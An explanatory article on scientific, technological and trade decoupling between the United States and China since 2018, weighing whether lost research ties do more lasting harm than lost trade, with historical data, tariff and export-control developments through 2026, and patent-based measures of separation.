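# Scientific and technological decoupling between the United States and China, and whether losing intellectual ties is worse than losing trade

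## What does decoupling mean, and what ties did the two countries have?

Decoupling is the reduction of close ties between countries. Since about 2018 the word has referred mostly to the United States and China, which spent four decades building extensive trade, a shared technology industry and the largest scientific partnership between any two countries, and have since undone parts of all three. Governments cut some ties deliberately, through tariffs, visa refusals and export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of certain goods, software or know-how abroad). Companies and researchers also cut ties without being ordered to. A company may move a factory because it fears the next tariff, or a professor may let a joint project lapse because the paperwork has become intimidating. Public debate has mostly been about trade, but some scholars hold that losing contact between researchers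 does more harm, or takes longer to repair. Testing that claim requires first distinguishing the kinds of ties.

Economic decoupling is the reduction of trade, investment and shared supply chains. In *Defining the Great Global Decoupling*, former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd (2019) divided it into trade, direct investment, technology, capital markets and currency. He examined each separately because he suspected that the word "decoupling" implied a far more complete separation than the figures supported. Technological decoupling is the splitting of technology sectors, so that each country relies on its own chips, software, patents and standards. Rudd counted it as part of economic decoupling, but it needs its own name because a country can keep buying the other's toys and soybeans while refusing its telecoms equipment. Intellectual decoupling is the reduction of exchange between researchers: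 joint work, study abroad, visits, conferences, and reading and citing each other.

The three overlap. If an American software company closes its laboratory in Beijing, it withdraws an investment, moves the two countries' technology sectors further apart, and closes a place where Chinese and American engineers learned from one another. The initiative comes from Beijing as well as Washington. Rudd thought Beijing might well do the most to speed up the economic separation, in the name of self-reliance. *U.S.-China Decoupling*, by the political scientist David Shambaugh (2019), counted China's internet censorship and its limits on foreign firms as decoupling that had already happened.

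De-risking, which European and then American officials contrasted with decoupling in 2023, is a narrower policy of cutting only the ties that a government judges dangerous. Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, made the case for it in *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations*. According to excerpts printed in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU President Charts Independent China Path*, she wanted to keep "economic, societal, political or scientific" ties. Four weeks later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States was "for de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling", and, as The Hindu reported, that export controls would stay confined to technologies that could tilt the military balance. He called this approach a "small yard, high fence", a phrase that commentators at Brookings picked up. How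 much de-risking differs from decoupling depends on how many technologies a government restricts. A great deal of research has both civilian and military uses, so a government that judges a whole field dangerous can decouple that field and still describe the policy as de-risking.

### A chip, a patent and an engineer

Suppose a company in California designs a new chip. Its work can reach China in at least three forms, and a border affects each differently.

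Finished chips are physical goods that customs officers can count as they are shipped, so their sale appears in the trade figures. A government can stop them at the port. If it changes its mind a year later, shipments can resume, provided the buyer has not found another supplier. The buyer can use a chip without learning much about how to design one.

A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from using an invention and also makes a description of that invention public. An engineer in Shenzhen can read an American patent as soon as the patent office publishes it. The patent has force only in the United States, so the company must file again in China if it wants protection there. A government can, however, interrupt the licence and any help the seller would have given the licensee.

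The designers also know why the layout looks as it does, which simulation results to distrust, and what to try when the first batch fails. They could write some of this down, but much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with someone and which is hard to put on paper. It moves when an engineer changes jobs, when a student spends five years in a laboratory, or when two teams debug the same design together, and it doesn't appear in customs records.

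In the 1970s, the Chinese government went on a buying spree for advanced foreign equipment, then had trouble absorbing it because it lacked trained technicians, according to *From Collaboration to Controversy*, Amanda DeMarco's (2024) history of the two countries' first science agreement. American officials understood that training Chinese technicians would make it easier to sell China American machines. Trade in goods and the movement of skill were therefore complements, and losing one could lower the value of the other. It is less clear how far that holds for a rich country with strong universities. In 1978 China was just emerging from the Cultural Revolution, the decade of political upheaval that had ravaged its science and higher education, but by 2018 it could train hundreds of thousands of its own engineers.

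The forms also show up in different data, which makes decoupling hard to measure. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great-power competition, said in an interview with Falci (2022), *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling*, that one could count government plans for self-reliance, count papers with authors in both countries, or measure how often patents in one country cite patents in the other. Ding thought these measures gave conflicting answers, since patent citations between the two countries had fallen but joint papers had not dropped comparably. None of the three measures tacit knowledge directly, though joint papers come closest.

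### How knowledge moves between researchers

Published papers are the most open channel. Anyone with a subscription, and often anyone at all, can read them, and neither government could do much to stop this short of censoring its own scientists. But Americans cite Chinese papers relatively little. *Publications Output*, a survey of world science by the US National Science Foundation, compares how often one country's researchers cite another's papers with how often they would if they ignored nationality. On this index, where 1 is neutral, American citations of Chinese papers published in 2020 scored 0.48, while American citations of British papers scored 1.37. Researchers everywhere favour work from their own country, and language surely plays a part, so the low figure doesn't prove neglect, but it does suggest that Americans did not use a good deal of the Chinese science available to them.

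Open software is similar, except that people abroad can use it immediately. When a programmer posts code for anyone to download and modify, the users who report faults and contribute fixes come into regular contact with people they may never meet.

Joint authorship is a deeper tie, because people who write a paper together have usually shared data and methods. It is also the tie that researchers measure most often, since every paper lists its authors' addresses. The National Science Foundation treats a paper as international if it carries institutional addresses in two countries, so a paper by a single scientist with posts in both Ohio and Wuhan can count as a collaboration. Papers also come out long after the work begins, which is why *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) calls them a lagging indicator.

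Students and postdoctoral researchers carry the most tacit knowledge because they stay for years. According to *Chinese Science Policy at a Crossroads*, in Issues in Science and Technology, about 50,000 Chinese scientists earned doctorates at American universities between 2006 and 2016, and about 70 percent of Chinese holders of advanced American degrees in science and engineering made their careers at American institutions. Those who returned to China often kept writing papers with their old laboratories. The United States therefore gained staff, China gained returning experts, and both countries gained people with contacts in the other.

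Visits and conferences are brief, but they let researchers hear about failed experiments, which journals seldom publish, and find people they would like to work with. Companies get similar benefits from laboratories abroad. Ding pointed out that Google's and Microsoft's research centres in China gave the companies local talent and a view of Chinese work in artificial intelligence, while critics in Washington worried that China gained more from the centres than the companies did.

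### From three joint papers to about 55,000

For two decades, the United States and China had almost no scientific ties. China sent no students to the United States from the 1950s until the academic year 1974/75, according to the Institute of International Education's *Open Doors Fact Sheet* (2012). Small scholarly exchanges began after President Nixon's opening to Beijing in 1972, and in 1978 both governments found reasons to expand them quickly. The Carter administration wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Deng Xiaoping, by then China's dominant leader, wanted science to revive the economy. That July, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, took the heads of the National Science Foundation, NASA and the National Institutes of Health to Beijing. Not all of them were motivated by rivalry with the Soviet Union. "We really believed that international science cooperation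 was just a good thing," one of them, Richard Atkinson, told DeMarco in 2024. The first 52 students and scholars left for the United States on 26 December 1978, according to Hamilton College's *Bridging Minds Across the Pacific*.

Carter and Deng signed the Science and Technology Agreement, the first major agreement between the two governments, on 31 January 1979. Article 3, as reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, lists nearly the same channels as those above: exchange of scientists and students, exchange of information, joint research, and joint courses and conferences. The agreement promised no money and ran for five years at a time. The substance was in narrower accords under it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) counts roughly 30 protocols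 between agencies and 40 sub-agreements, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety. The governments renewed the agreement, mostly as a formality, until disputes over intellectual property led to short extensions in 2016 and 2017 and an amended text in 2018. They renewed it again in December 2024.

The agreement did not cover export controls. American agencies and CoCom, a committee of Western governments, continued to decide case by case which advanced equipment China could buy. DeMarco found that both Chinese and American partners complained about the delays. So even in the friendliest years, the two governments had much looser rules for exchanging people than for selling sensitive goods.

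Joint research then grew rapidly. Wagner, Bornmann and Leydesdorff (2014), in *Recent Developments in China-U.S. Cooperation in Science*, counted 3 joint papers in 1978, 2,594 in 2000 and 20,371 in 2012, by which time China had overtaken Britain as America's most frequent partner. In 2000 Chinese and American scientists were about equally likely to be first author, who is usually the person who led the work. In 2012 Chinese scientists were first author on 11,319 papers and Americans on 7,391. Simon and Wagner, using a broader database, found that joint papers peaked at about 55,000 in 2017. Among American papers with a foreign co-author, the share with a Chinese co-author rose from 7.0 percent in 2004 to 25.6 percent in 2018, according to the National Science Foundation. China depended more on American partners, who co-authored 44 percent of its international papers in 2018, according to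 an earlier edition of the foundation's *Publications Output*.

U.S. trade with China and the number of Chinese students in the United States both grew seven- or eightfold in about twenty years, and joint papers grew as much in twelve. American imports of Chinese goods rose from $71 billion in 1998 to $540 billion in 2018, and exports to China rose from $14 billion to $120 billion, according to unadjusted figures in the Washington Examiner's *U.S.-China rift gets a relationship status*. The number of Chinese students rose from 51,001 in 1998/99 to 363,341 in 2017/18, with the later figure coming from Open Doors' *Student Mobility Facts and Figures 2024* (2024).

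In 2017/18, 11,613 Americans studied in China, including those who went for a single term. There were roughly thirty Chinese students in the United States for each of them. Many people at American universities knew Chinese laboratories first-hand, but few of them had grown up in America.

Wagner and colleagues argued that scientists themselves drove the rapid growth in joint research. Their best evidence is a comparison with Russia. During the 1990s the American government spent more than $300 million a year on building research ties with Russia and encouraging civilian uses of its science. Russia's share of American international papers reached 3.9 percent in 1997 but fell to 2.4 percent by 2012. China had no such programme, yet its share rose from 2.5 percent to the largest of any country. The argument is persuasive for the American side but weaker for the Chinese side, where the government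 spent heavily on sending scientists abroad and on research in general. Russian science was also in decline anyway, which weakens the comparison. In 2014 Wagner and colleagues cautiously predicted that political opposition in Washington might have little effect on cooperation between individual scientists, a prediction that was tested after 2018.

### Where the word came from

"Decoupling" was a foreign policy term before it was applied to China. During the Cold War, as Gregory Treverton recalls, it described the danger that the security of America's allies might become separated from America's own. Its use for China can't be traced to one person. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Examiner that he used it informally in 2017, after the government opened the trade investigation that led to the tariffs, but that he was not the first. Rudd dated its arrival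 in think-tank writing to May 2018, and its adoption by Steve Bannon, President Trump's former chief strategist, to about six months later. Shambaugh credited the idea to Bannon and to Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser. These accounts are broadly consistent if trade specialists used the word first and political advocates then made it a cause.

In October 2018 the analyst John Lee, in *Killing Chimerica*, called decoupling "Beltway speak" for a new drive to cut China's access to American "markets, knowledge and cooperation". The term therefore covered knowledge almost from the start, but the trade war soon drew attention away from that part of its meaning. In September 2019 Stephen Myrow, a policy consultant in Washington, defined decoupling as the creation of "two distinct economic systems", without mentioning science.

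Officials mostly distanced themselves from the idea of decoupling. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, used the word in March 2019 to dismiss the idea as wishful thinking. When Vice President Mike Pence was asked that October whether the administration sought to decouple, he answered with "a resounding no". Writing six weeks later, Shambaugh considered the denial irrelevant because much had already decoupled. Regular dialogues between the two governments had fallen from nearly a hundred to a handful in three years, both sides were refusing more visas to scholars, and joint academic research outside the sciences had become nearly impossible. Shambaugh called this "a partial decoupling of the intellectual communities of both countries".

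## What exactly is the claim, and who makes it?

The claim that losing intellectual ties is worse than losing trade could mean at least four things: that the loss does more total harm, that it is harder to reverse, that it hurts the country that imposes it more than it hurts the rival, or that it removes the mutual understanding that keeps rivals from miscalculating. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. For example, ending cooperation in a small research field might do little total harm but be permanent.

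Few writers directly compare losing intellectual ties with losing trade. Most argue that cutting academic exchange does more harm than good, which is a weaker claim, since such a policy can still do far less damage than a trade war.

### Who loses more

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, came close to a direct comparison in August 2020, while the Trump administration was ending exchange programmes with China. In *Why cultural decoupling from China and barring Chinese students will hurt the US more*, published in the South China Morning Post, he granted that the logic of economic decoupling "at least sounds compelling", because China benefits from its economic ties with the United States and cutting them must therefore weaken Chinese growth.

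He saw no such logic in cutting cultural, educational and journalistic ties. The Chinese government already regarded these as channels for American infiltration, so Washington did Beijing a favour by withdrawing Peace Corps volunteers and Fulbright teachers, who often worked in remote parts of China. When the administration expelled 60 Chinese journalists, it gave Beijing an excuse to throw out the best American reporters, whose work had helped American officials follow events in China. Pei also expected that if Washington barred Chinese science students, they would train in other rich countries and then often go home, whereas about 90 percent of those who earned American doctorates in science and engineering stayed in the United States for at least ten years.

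Pei was arguing about relative advantage. He did not estimate the size of either loss, and he left open whether economic decoupling would contain China. His comparison between the countries is also narrower than the headline suggests. Project Syndicate's original title, *Cultural Decoupling from China Will Hurt the US*, did not include the word "more". Pei explicitly said that America would suffer "far more than China" only when discussing the journalists, though his account of the students implies it too.

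Mary Gallagher, then a political scientist at the University of Michigan, extended the comparison to academic life as a whole. In an essay in *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, edited by Scott Kennedy (2024), she wrote that a complete academic break would hurt the United States more than China, because it would isolate American universities and weaken the country in technological competition. The collection, by American and Chinese scholars, grew out of two conferences held by Peking University and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Gallagher was advising universities on what case to make to the public, and she offered no measurements to support the comparison. Simon and Wagner reached a similar conclusion in 2025. According to Inkstick's *Ditching US-China Science Cooperation May Backfire*, they argue that a United States that abandons openness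 risks weakening itself more than it weakens China.

Some Chinese commentators agree. Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) cited Chinese experts who thought a proposed American ban on federal funding for joint research could backfire and was unlikely to cripple Chinese science. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in discouraging the ban. Researchers at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies, which hosted the Beijing conference behind Kennedy's collection, disagreed about technology. They expected China to lose more than the United States, partly because it would struggle to draw home people who had studied in America, as Kinling Lo reported in *Beijing will come out of decoupling worse off than the US*.

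Which loss is worse probably depends on the field, since the country that is behind has more to learn from contact. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell, pointed out in Kennedy's collection that Chinese companies lead in lithium-ion batteries, solar power and offshore wind, and that American firms would need to license and learn from them to catch up.

### How much harm in total

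One theoretical reason to expect a large total loss from cutting intellectual ties is that many people can use an idea at the same time. Only one buyer at a time can use a chip, but every laboratory in the world can simultaneously use a method discovered in Shanghai. If a government blocks a shipment of chips, the seller can usually find another buyer, and the loss is the gap between what the two would pay. Blocking an idea forces everyone cut off from it to do without it or pay to discover it again.

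In Kennedy's collection, the economist Scott Rozelle gave an example of the second outcome. The Wolf Amendment, a 2011 American law, restricts NASA from working bilaterally with China. China then began testing its own technologies and made several breakthroughs independently, presumably duplicating some research done elsewhere.

Weiss credited joint research on folic acid with preventing millions of stillbirths and birth defects, and a joint trial in Shanghai with showing that breast self-examination was ineffective, which helped make mammograms standard. Shih and Wagner (2024), in *The Trap of Securitizing Science*, reported that other researchers cite joint Chinese and American work more than work by either country alone. That fits the view that collaboration improves some research, although the strongest scientists may also be the most likely to find partners abroad.

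Cheng Li, a China specialist then at the Brookings Institution, made one of the firmest cases that ending exchange does more harm than good. In *The deception and detriment of US-China cultural and educational decoupling* (Brookings, 2020), he held that the costs of ending educational and cultural exchange "far outweigh the benefits". He argued that the United States would lose knowledge of China, influence over Chinese opinion, and researchers. People born in China made up 27 percent of the leading artificial intelligence researchers working in the United States, nearly as many as the 31 percent born in America. Li did not compare these losses with the harm from the tariffs.

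*Counting the cost of US-China decoupling*, published by CEIBS, a business school in Shanghai, compares the economic and technological effects of decoupling, but only for China. According to the paper, China could withstand the economic cost in the short to medium term, while its technological innovation would slow greatly and almost immediately. But the restrictions it considered included limits on selling technology to Chinese firms. A slowdown that follows a ban on advanced equipment results from lost trade as much as from lost contact between researchers.

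Another weakness of the theory of shared ideas is that published papers cross the border anyway, so a break in collaboration mainly stops the exchange of unpublished knowledge. That is a smaller loss than a break in the flow of ideas altogether. Shared ideas can also benefit the world without benefiting every government. In *Decoupling in science and education* (2021), Tang, Cao and colleagues regard the separation as damaging to both countries, but they note that 19 of the 23 scientists responsible for China's strategic weapons programmes had studied or worked abroad, ten of them in the United States. People who want to restrict exchange for security reasons start from facts like this.

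### Whether the ties come back

Tang and colleagues also argued that the loss is hard to reverse. They warned that suspicion between the two societies could take years to dispel, or "even reach a point of no return". Hysteresis is the general term for a change that persists after its cause has gone.

Two features of research make hysteresis plausible. Tacit knowledge travels with people, so it stops moving when they stop travelling. New ties also grow out of old ones. For example, a scientist who trained in Ohio and now runs a laboratory in Wuhan might send her best students to her old supervisor, who introduces them to other people. Kennedy thought that a single visit or meeting might be worth little, but that the value "increases exponentially over time through repetition". He also found that talking with Chinese colleagues corrected their misunderstandings of the United States better than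 Western written material did. This is the testimony of one organiser of such meetings, though it matches what many scientists say about laboratories.

In March 2026, NeurIPS, a leading annual conference on machine learning, published a handbook that appeared to ban researchers from every institution on a broad American sanctions list, including several Chinese technology companies. The organisers withdrew the rule after four days and apologised, explaining that they had meant to ban only those on a list of drug traffickers and terrorist groups. By then Chinese professional bodies had called for a boycott and revoked funding for Chinese scientists who wanted to attend, and some scientists had refused to help oversee peer review. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the fallout was continuing weeks later. A few weeks is too short to prove that the fallout is permanent,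 but it did outlast the rule that caused it.

The shrinking supply of American experts on China is a slower and more serious problem. Kevin Chen, a researcher in Singapore, described it in *China opens door to 100,000 American students*, after President Xi Jinping offered in 2026 to host that many over five years. Nearly 15,000 Americans were studying in China around 2012, and fewer than 2,000 in 2026. Chen argued that the offer alone would not bring them back. The American government ended the Fulbright programme in China in 2020 and halted its main grants for university language and area studies in late 2025. Students also believe that time in China will keep them from holding a security clearance, and some of the offices that might have hired them are closing or shrinking. Meredith Chen (2026), in *Fewer opportunities, less passion, no clue?*, also blamed missing career paths and political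 friction. These problems are linked, so a government that fixes only one may see little result.

An example with invented numbers shows how slow recovery could be. Suppose that researchers in two countries have 100 working partnerships when a political break begins. Each year a fifth of the remaining partnerships lapse, as people retire, change subject or lose touch, and no new ones form. After five years 100 × 0.8⁵, or about 33, are left. When the break ends, the surviving partners introduce new ones, and the total grows by 5 percent a year. Returning to 100 would take ln(100/32.8) ÷ ln(1.05), or about 23 years, which is about four and a half years of recovery for each year of separation.

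The result changes a good deal if researchers keep reading each other's papers. Partners who follow each other's work have less to catch up on, so perhaps only a tenth of partnerships lapse each year. Then 59 of the 100 partnerships remain after five years, and recovery at 5 percent a year takes about 11 years instead of 23. Readers can also write to authors they have never met. If that adds 5 partnerships a year on top of the 5 percent growth, the 59 become 100 in about five years, and even the 33 would reach 100 in eight or nine. Slow recovery therefore depends heavily on the assumption that new ties grow only out of existing ones.

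Some of that reading continues. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, and an influential Chinese account on the messaging service WeChat carried a faithful summary the next day, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Chinese reading of American work probably does more to preserve the ties than American reading of Chinese work, since Americans cite Chinese papers comparatively little.

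The 5 percent rate is a guess, and a pessimistic one by past standards. Tang and colleagues estimate that joint papers grew about 20 percent a year from 1980 to 2019. At that rate, the 33 partnerships would return to 100 in about six years. That pace is unlikely to return, because China was building a modern research system almost from nothing in those decades, but the true rate could lie anywhere between the two. Slow growth alone is also not a point of no return, which would require something more, such as the retirement of the last people able to make introductions or a lasting switch to partners elsewhere.

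Some ties have also proved tougher than the example assumes. When American and Chinese scholars met in Beijing in July 2023, most had not seen colleagues from the other country in person for three and a half years. Kennedy and his co-author Yu Tiejun recalled that there was "no ice to break" and that candid conversation resumed within minutes. But those scholars had become friends in better years, so their ease with one another is no evidence about the students who would have first met during the gap. A more striking claim, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), is that joint research on governing AI intensified while official cooperation on it broke down.

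Trade also has hysteresis. A manufacturer that takes on a Chinese supplier pays to find it, test its parts, make tools to fit them and learn whom to call when a shipment is late. It can't recover these sunk costs if it leaves. If a tariff drives it to Vietnam, it has to pay them again, and when the tariff ends, it will return only if China is cheaper by enough to justify a third round of spending. By then, its engineers will also have built up tacit knowledge with the Vietnamese supplier. But companies have a profit motive to rebuild useful links and the money to do it quickly, while a professor who has lost a partner abroad may have neither. This is a reason to expect trade to recover faster, though it is far from proof.

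### What keeps rivals from miscalculating

The last version of the claim concerns war. Jie Dalei, a security scholar at Peking University, argued in Kennedy's collection that strategic competition leaves less room for error than earlier engagement did, so the two governments need to understand each other better just as it is becoming harder. He gave examples of American misreadings. Xi said in 2013 that political differences across the Taiwan Strait could not pass "from generation to generation", but American analysts have often reported him as saying that the Taiwan question itself could not pass to the next generation, which suggests a deadline. They have also taken the Communist Party's phrase *gan yu douzheng*, commonly translated as "dare to fight", as evidence of preparation for war, although *douzheng* can also mean to struggle or strive.

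Jie's readings are charitable, and a more suspicious analyst could dispute them. The Taiwan example also partly weakens his case, because Xi made the remark when exchange between the two countries was growing fast, and a large community of experts didn't stop the misreading from spreading. Such experts can correct the error, as Jie did, provided that officials listen to them.

Andrew Mertha, who directs the China programme at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies, traced this sense of purpose to the Vietnam War. Some founders of American China studies believed that ignorance of Asia had led the United States into that war, and they hoped to educate decision-makers to prevent a repeat. Mertha accepted that keeping contact open might mean losing some autonomy and even some security, but he saw a "far greater risk" in closing off access and knowledge. He also conceded that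 many people now believe the China scholars got China wrong, which limits their influence in Washington. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Axios' *The stakes of a swift U.S.-China decoupling* (2020) that it could be "really dangerous" for the United States to lose sight of Chinese technology, and World Politics Review's *US-China Tech War* warned of a "blind spot that is itself a national security risk". On the Chinese side, Sun and Zhang (2025) argued in *Academic Exchanges, Cooperation More Important Than Ever* that exchanges between people often steady the relationship when political and economic ties falter, and that narrower channels raise the risk of misjudgment.

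Kennedy reported, however, that several contributors, both American and Chinese, saw limited value in these exchanges for the time being. Restrictions narrow what visitors can learn, and some contributors feared that scholars were censoring themselves to keep their access.

An older and more widely held theory is that trade keeps the peace. Alex Lo, in *Why decoupling is dangerous for everyone*, traced it to Adam Smith and David Hume, who thought that commerce encouraged sympathy between nations. Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* that Europe's economies had become so entangled that war between them was futile. Richard Rosecrance revived the idea in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986). On this theory, a country with a stake in another's economy has a reason not to destroy it. Kevin Rudd's warning in UC San Diego's *Robert F. Ellsworth Memorial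 Lecture* (2019) belongs to the same tradition. He said that advocates of comprehensive decoupling were creating the conditions for a real Second Cold War instead of a rhetorical one.

The standard objection is 1914, when Germany and Britain went to war despite trading more with each other than any other two countries in Europe. Lo replied that trade should still lower the odds of war even when it can't prevent one, which is reasonable but hard to test on one case.

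Trade and scholarship should also help prevent different kinds of war. Trade makes a deliberate war more expensive and gives millions of exporters, workers and investors a reason to object. Mutual understanding matters more for preventing a war that neither side wants, in which each misreads the other's intentions during a crisis. Trade is therefore the more important tie to keep if the greatest danger over Taiwan is a deliberate decision in Beijing, but if it is a misread signal, a few hundred people who know the other capital well might matter more than billions of dollars in soybeans. Weiss treated trade and scholarship as complementary. She called scientific and other ties "a bulwark and deterrent against escalation", and thought that cutting them would leave each government with less incentive for restraint.

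Trade can also frighten the people who depend on it. In polls Gallagher cited, the share of Americans who viewed China favourably fell from 44 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2023. She blamed the pandemic for much of the fall, because supply shortages showed Americans how much they relied on Chinese factories, and many came to fear that Beijing could use that reliance against the United States. The same fear then spread to American universities' reliance on Chinese students and scientists.

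## How far have trade and technology separated, and what does that cost?

U.S. goods imports from China are much lower than when those fears took hold, and more than half of the drop came in a single year. The table shows goods trade between the two countries in billions of dollars.

| Year | US exports to China | US imports from China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 120 | 540 | 660 |
| 2022 | 154 | 536 | 690 |
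| 2024 | 143 | 439 | 582 |
| 2025 | 106 | 308 | 415 |

Trade between the United States and China peaked in 2022, by the US Census Bureau's count, even though the tariffs of President Trump's first term were still in force. By 2025 it was 40 percent lower. Imports from China fell by $130.4 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (2026). Total trade fell about twice as much that year as it had over the previous six years of tariffs and talk about decoupling. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so they understate the decline.

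Total US goods imports still rose by $143.2 billion in 2025. Imports from Taiwan grew by $85.2 billion and imports from Vietnam by $57.3 billion, together slightly more than the fall in imports from China. In July 2026, imports from Mexico, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand all reached records, according to the bureau's *July 2026 Press Highlights* (2026).

Some of the trade surely moved from China to other countries, but much of Taiwan's growth probably has little to do with China. American companies are buying enormous quantities of equipment for AI data centres, and computers alone added $101.4 billion to imports in 2025. Customs also records goods by country of origin, so a laptop assembled in Vietnam from Chinese parts can count as Vietnamese. The figures therefore overstate how far American buyers have stopped relying on Chinese factories, though it is unclear by how much.

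Trade with China seems to have settled at its lower level. The American goods deficit with China was $17.9 billion in September 2026, according to Cohen's *The U.S. trade deficit narrowed to $105.0 billion in September*, close to the 2025 monthly average. The deficits with Mexico, Vietnam and Taiwan were all larger.

About half of countries belong to neither an American nor a Chinese trade bloc, according to *Playing with blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2024), which sorts countries by whether their costs of trading with the United States and with China rose or fell between 2015 and 2023. About a quarter fall into each bloc. The data stop before the tariffs of 2025.

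### Tariffs under a truce

Within three months of Trump's return to office in January 2025, the United States and China had raised tariffs to levels at which most trade stops being worthwhile. New American duties on Chinese goods reached 145 percent and Chinese duties on American goods 125 percent, according to the Hindustan Times' *A timeline of Trump and Xi's journey from tariff war* (2026). In May, negotiators in Geneva cut these to 30 and 10 percent. In October, Beijing widened its controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and weapons), and Trump answered with a further 100 percent tariff. Later that month, he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea.

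In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. His administration has been rebuilding them under other laws. In July it put a 12.5 percent tariff on goods from China and many other trading partners, which it accused of failing to keep out products of forced labour. On 25 November it proposed a general rate of 20 percent on Chinese goods, arguing that China builds more factories than its markets need. The new rate would include the forced-labour tariff but be added to duties from Trump's first term, and it could rise to 40 percent, according to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026).

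China still charges an extra 10 percent tariff on American goods. It has suspended another 24 percent until 10 January 2027, as The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026) reported. American officials will begin hearings on their new tariff two weeks after that date.

The two governments also agreed in September 2026 that each would lower tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The American list is mostly toys, kitchen appliances, bedding and baby products, and the Chinese list is mostly grain, meat, cosmetics, medical devices and coal, according to Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods* (2026). Together these goods made up about a tenth of trade between the two countries in 2024. Neither government has named a starting date.

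### Chips, minerals and investment

Advanced technology has gone the other way. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting computing power in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such remote access might supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 (cited in Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

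A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, days after its announcement and on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore and several other countries face licence requirements of their own, so American controls extend well beyond trade between the United States and China.

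China's strongest controls are on minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. Observers took the ban as retaliation for tighter US chip rules. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025 it added controls on seven rare earth elements.

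Beijing suspended the ban for a year after the Busan truce and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The concession is limited. China still requires export licences for these minerals and forbids sales to the American military, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). Officials can use licensing to slow shipments without announcing anything, so the published rules do not reliably show how much China exports.

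China also keeps some foreign technology out. In May 2023, its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have forbidden some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies, and required investors to report others. In 2026, the two governments set up a joint Board of Investment and a Board of Trade (Republic World, *China Suspends Additional 24% Tariff On US Imports For Two Months*, 2026).

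The two governments are negotiating over goods such as toasters and corn while they tighten, or suspend rather than lift, their controls on the goods that matter most to industry. Trade totals therefore can't show how far the two technology sectors have separated.

### Measuring separation with patents

One attempt to measure technological decoupling uses patents, which list the earlier inventions they build on. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2022; later version in *Management Science*, 2024) combines the full records of the American and Chinese patent offices and measures decoupling and dependence separately. Two countries decouple when neither builds on the other's inventions, and one depends on the other when it builds on the other's inventions more than the other builds on its. In COVID-19 vaccines, for example, China's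 Sinovac used inactivated virus while Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, so the two countries followed separate paths, regardless of which was ahead.

Both measures start from a ratio for each country. For China, the ratio is

(Chinese citations of US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (Chinese citations of Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

and the American ratio swaps the two countries. Dividing by the number of patents matters because a larger stock attracts more citations. A ratio of 1 means that a country's patents cite a foreign patent as readily as a domestic one, and 0 means that they never cite foreign patents. Then:

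- decoupling = 1 − (Chinese ratio + American ratio) ÷ 2
- China's dependence on the US = Chinese ratio − American ratio

Decoupling is measured from 0 (complete integration) to 1 (complete separation). Dependence is measured from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the United States depends more on China.

In an invented example, each country has a million patents. In one year Chinese patents cite a million Chinese patents and 100,000 American ones, a ratio of 0.10. American patents cite two million American patents and 40,000 Chinese ones, a ratio of 0.02. Decoupling is one minus the average of the two ratios, or 0.94, and Chinese dependence is the difference between them, or 0.08. If the Chinese ratio later fell to 0.06 and the American ratio rose to 0.06, decoupling would still be 0.94, but dependence would be zero. A policy to end China's dependence on America could therefore succeed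 without making the two countries any more separate.

Han and colleagues found that technological decoupling fell steadily from 2000, with slight signs of an increase from 2018. China's dependence on the United States rose until 2009 and then declined, even as the two countries' technology systems continued to integrate. By 2019 China led in about 43 percent of technology classes, after trailing in virtually all of them in 2000. It led in drones but still depended most on the United States in pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, software and smartphones.

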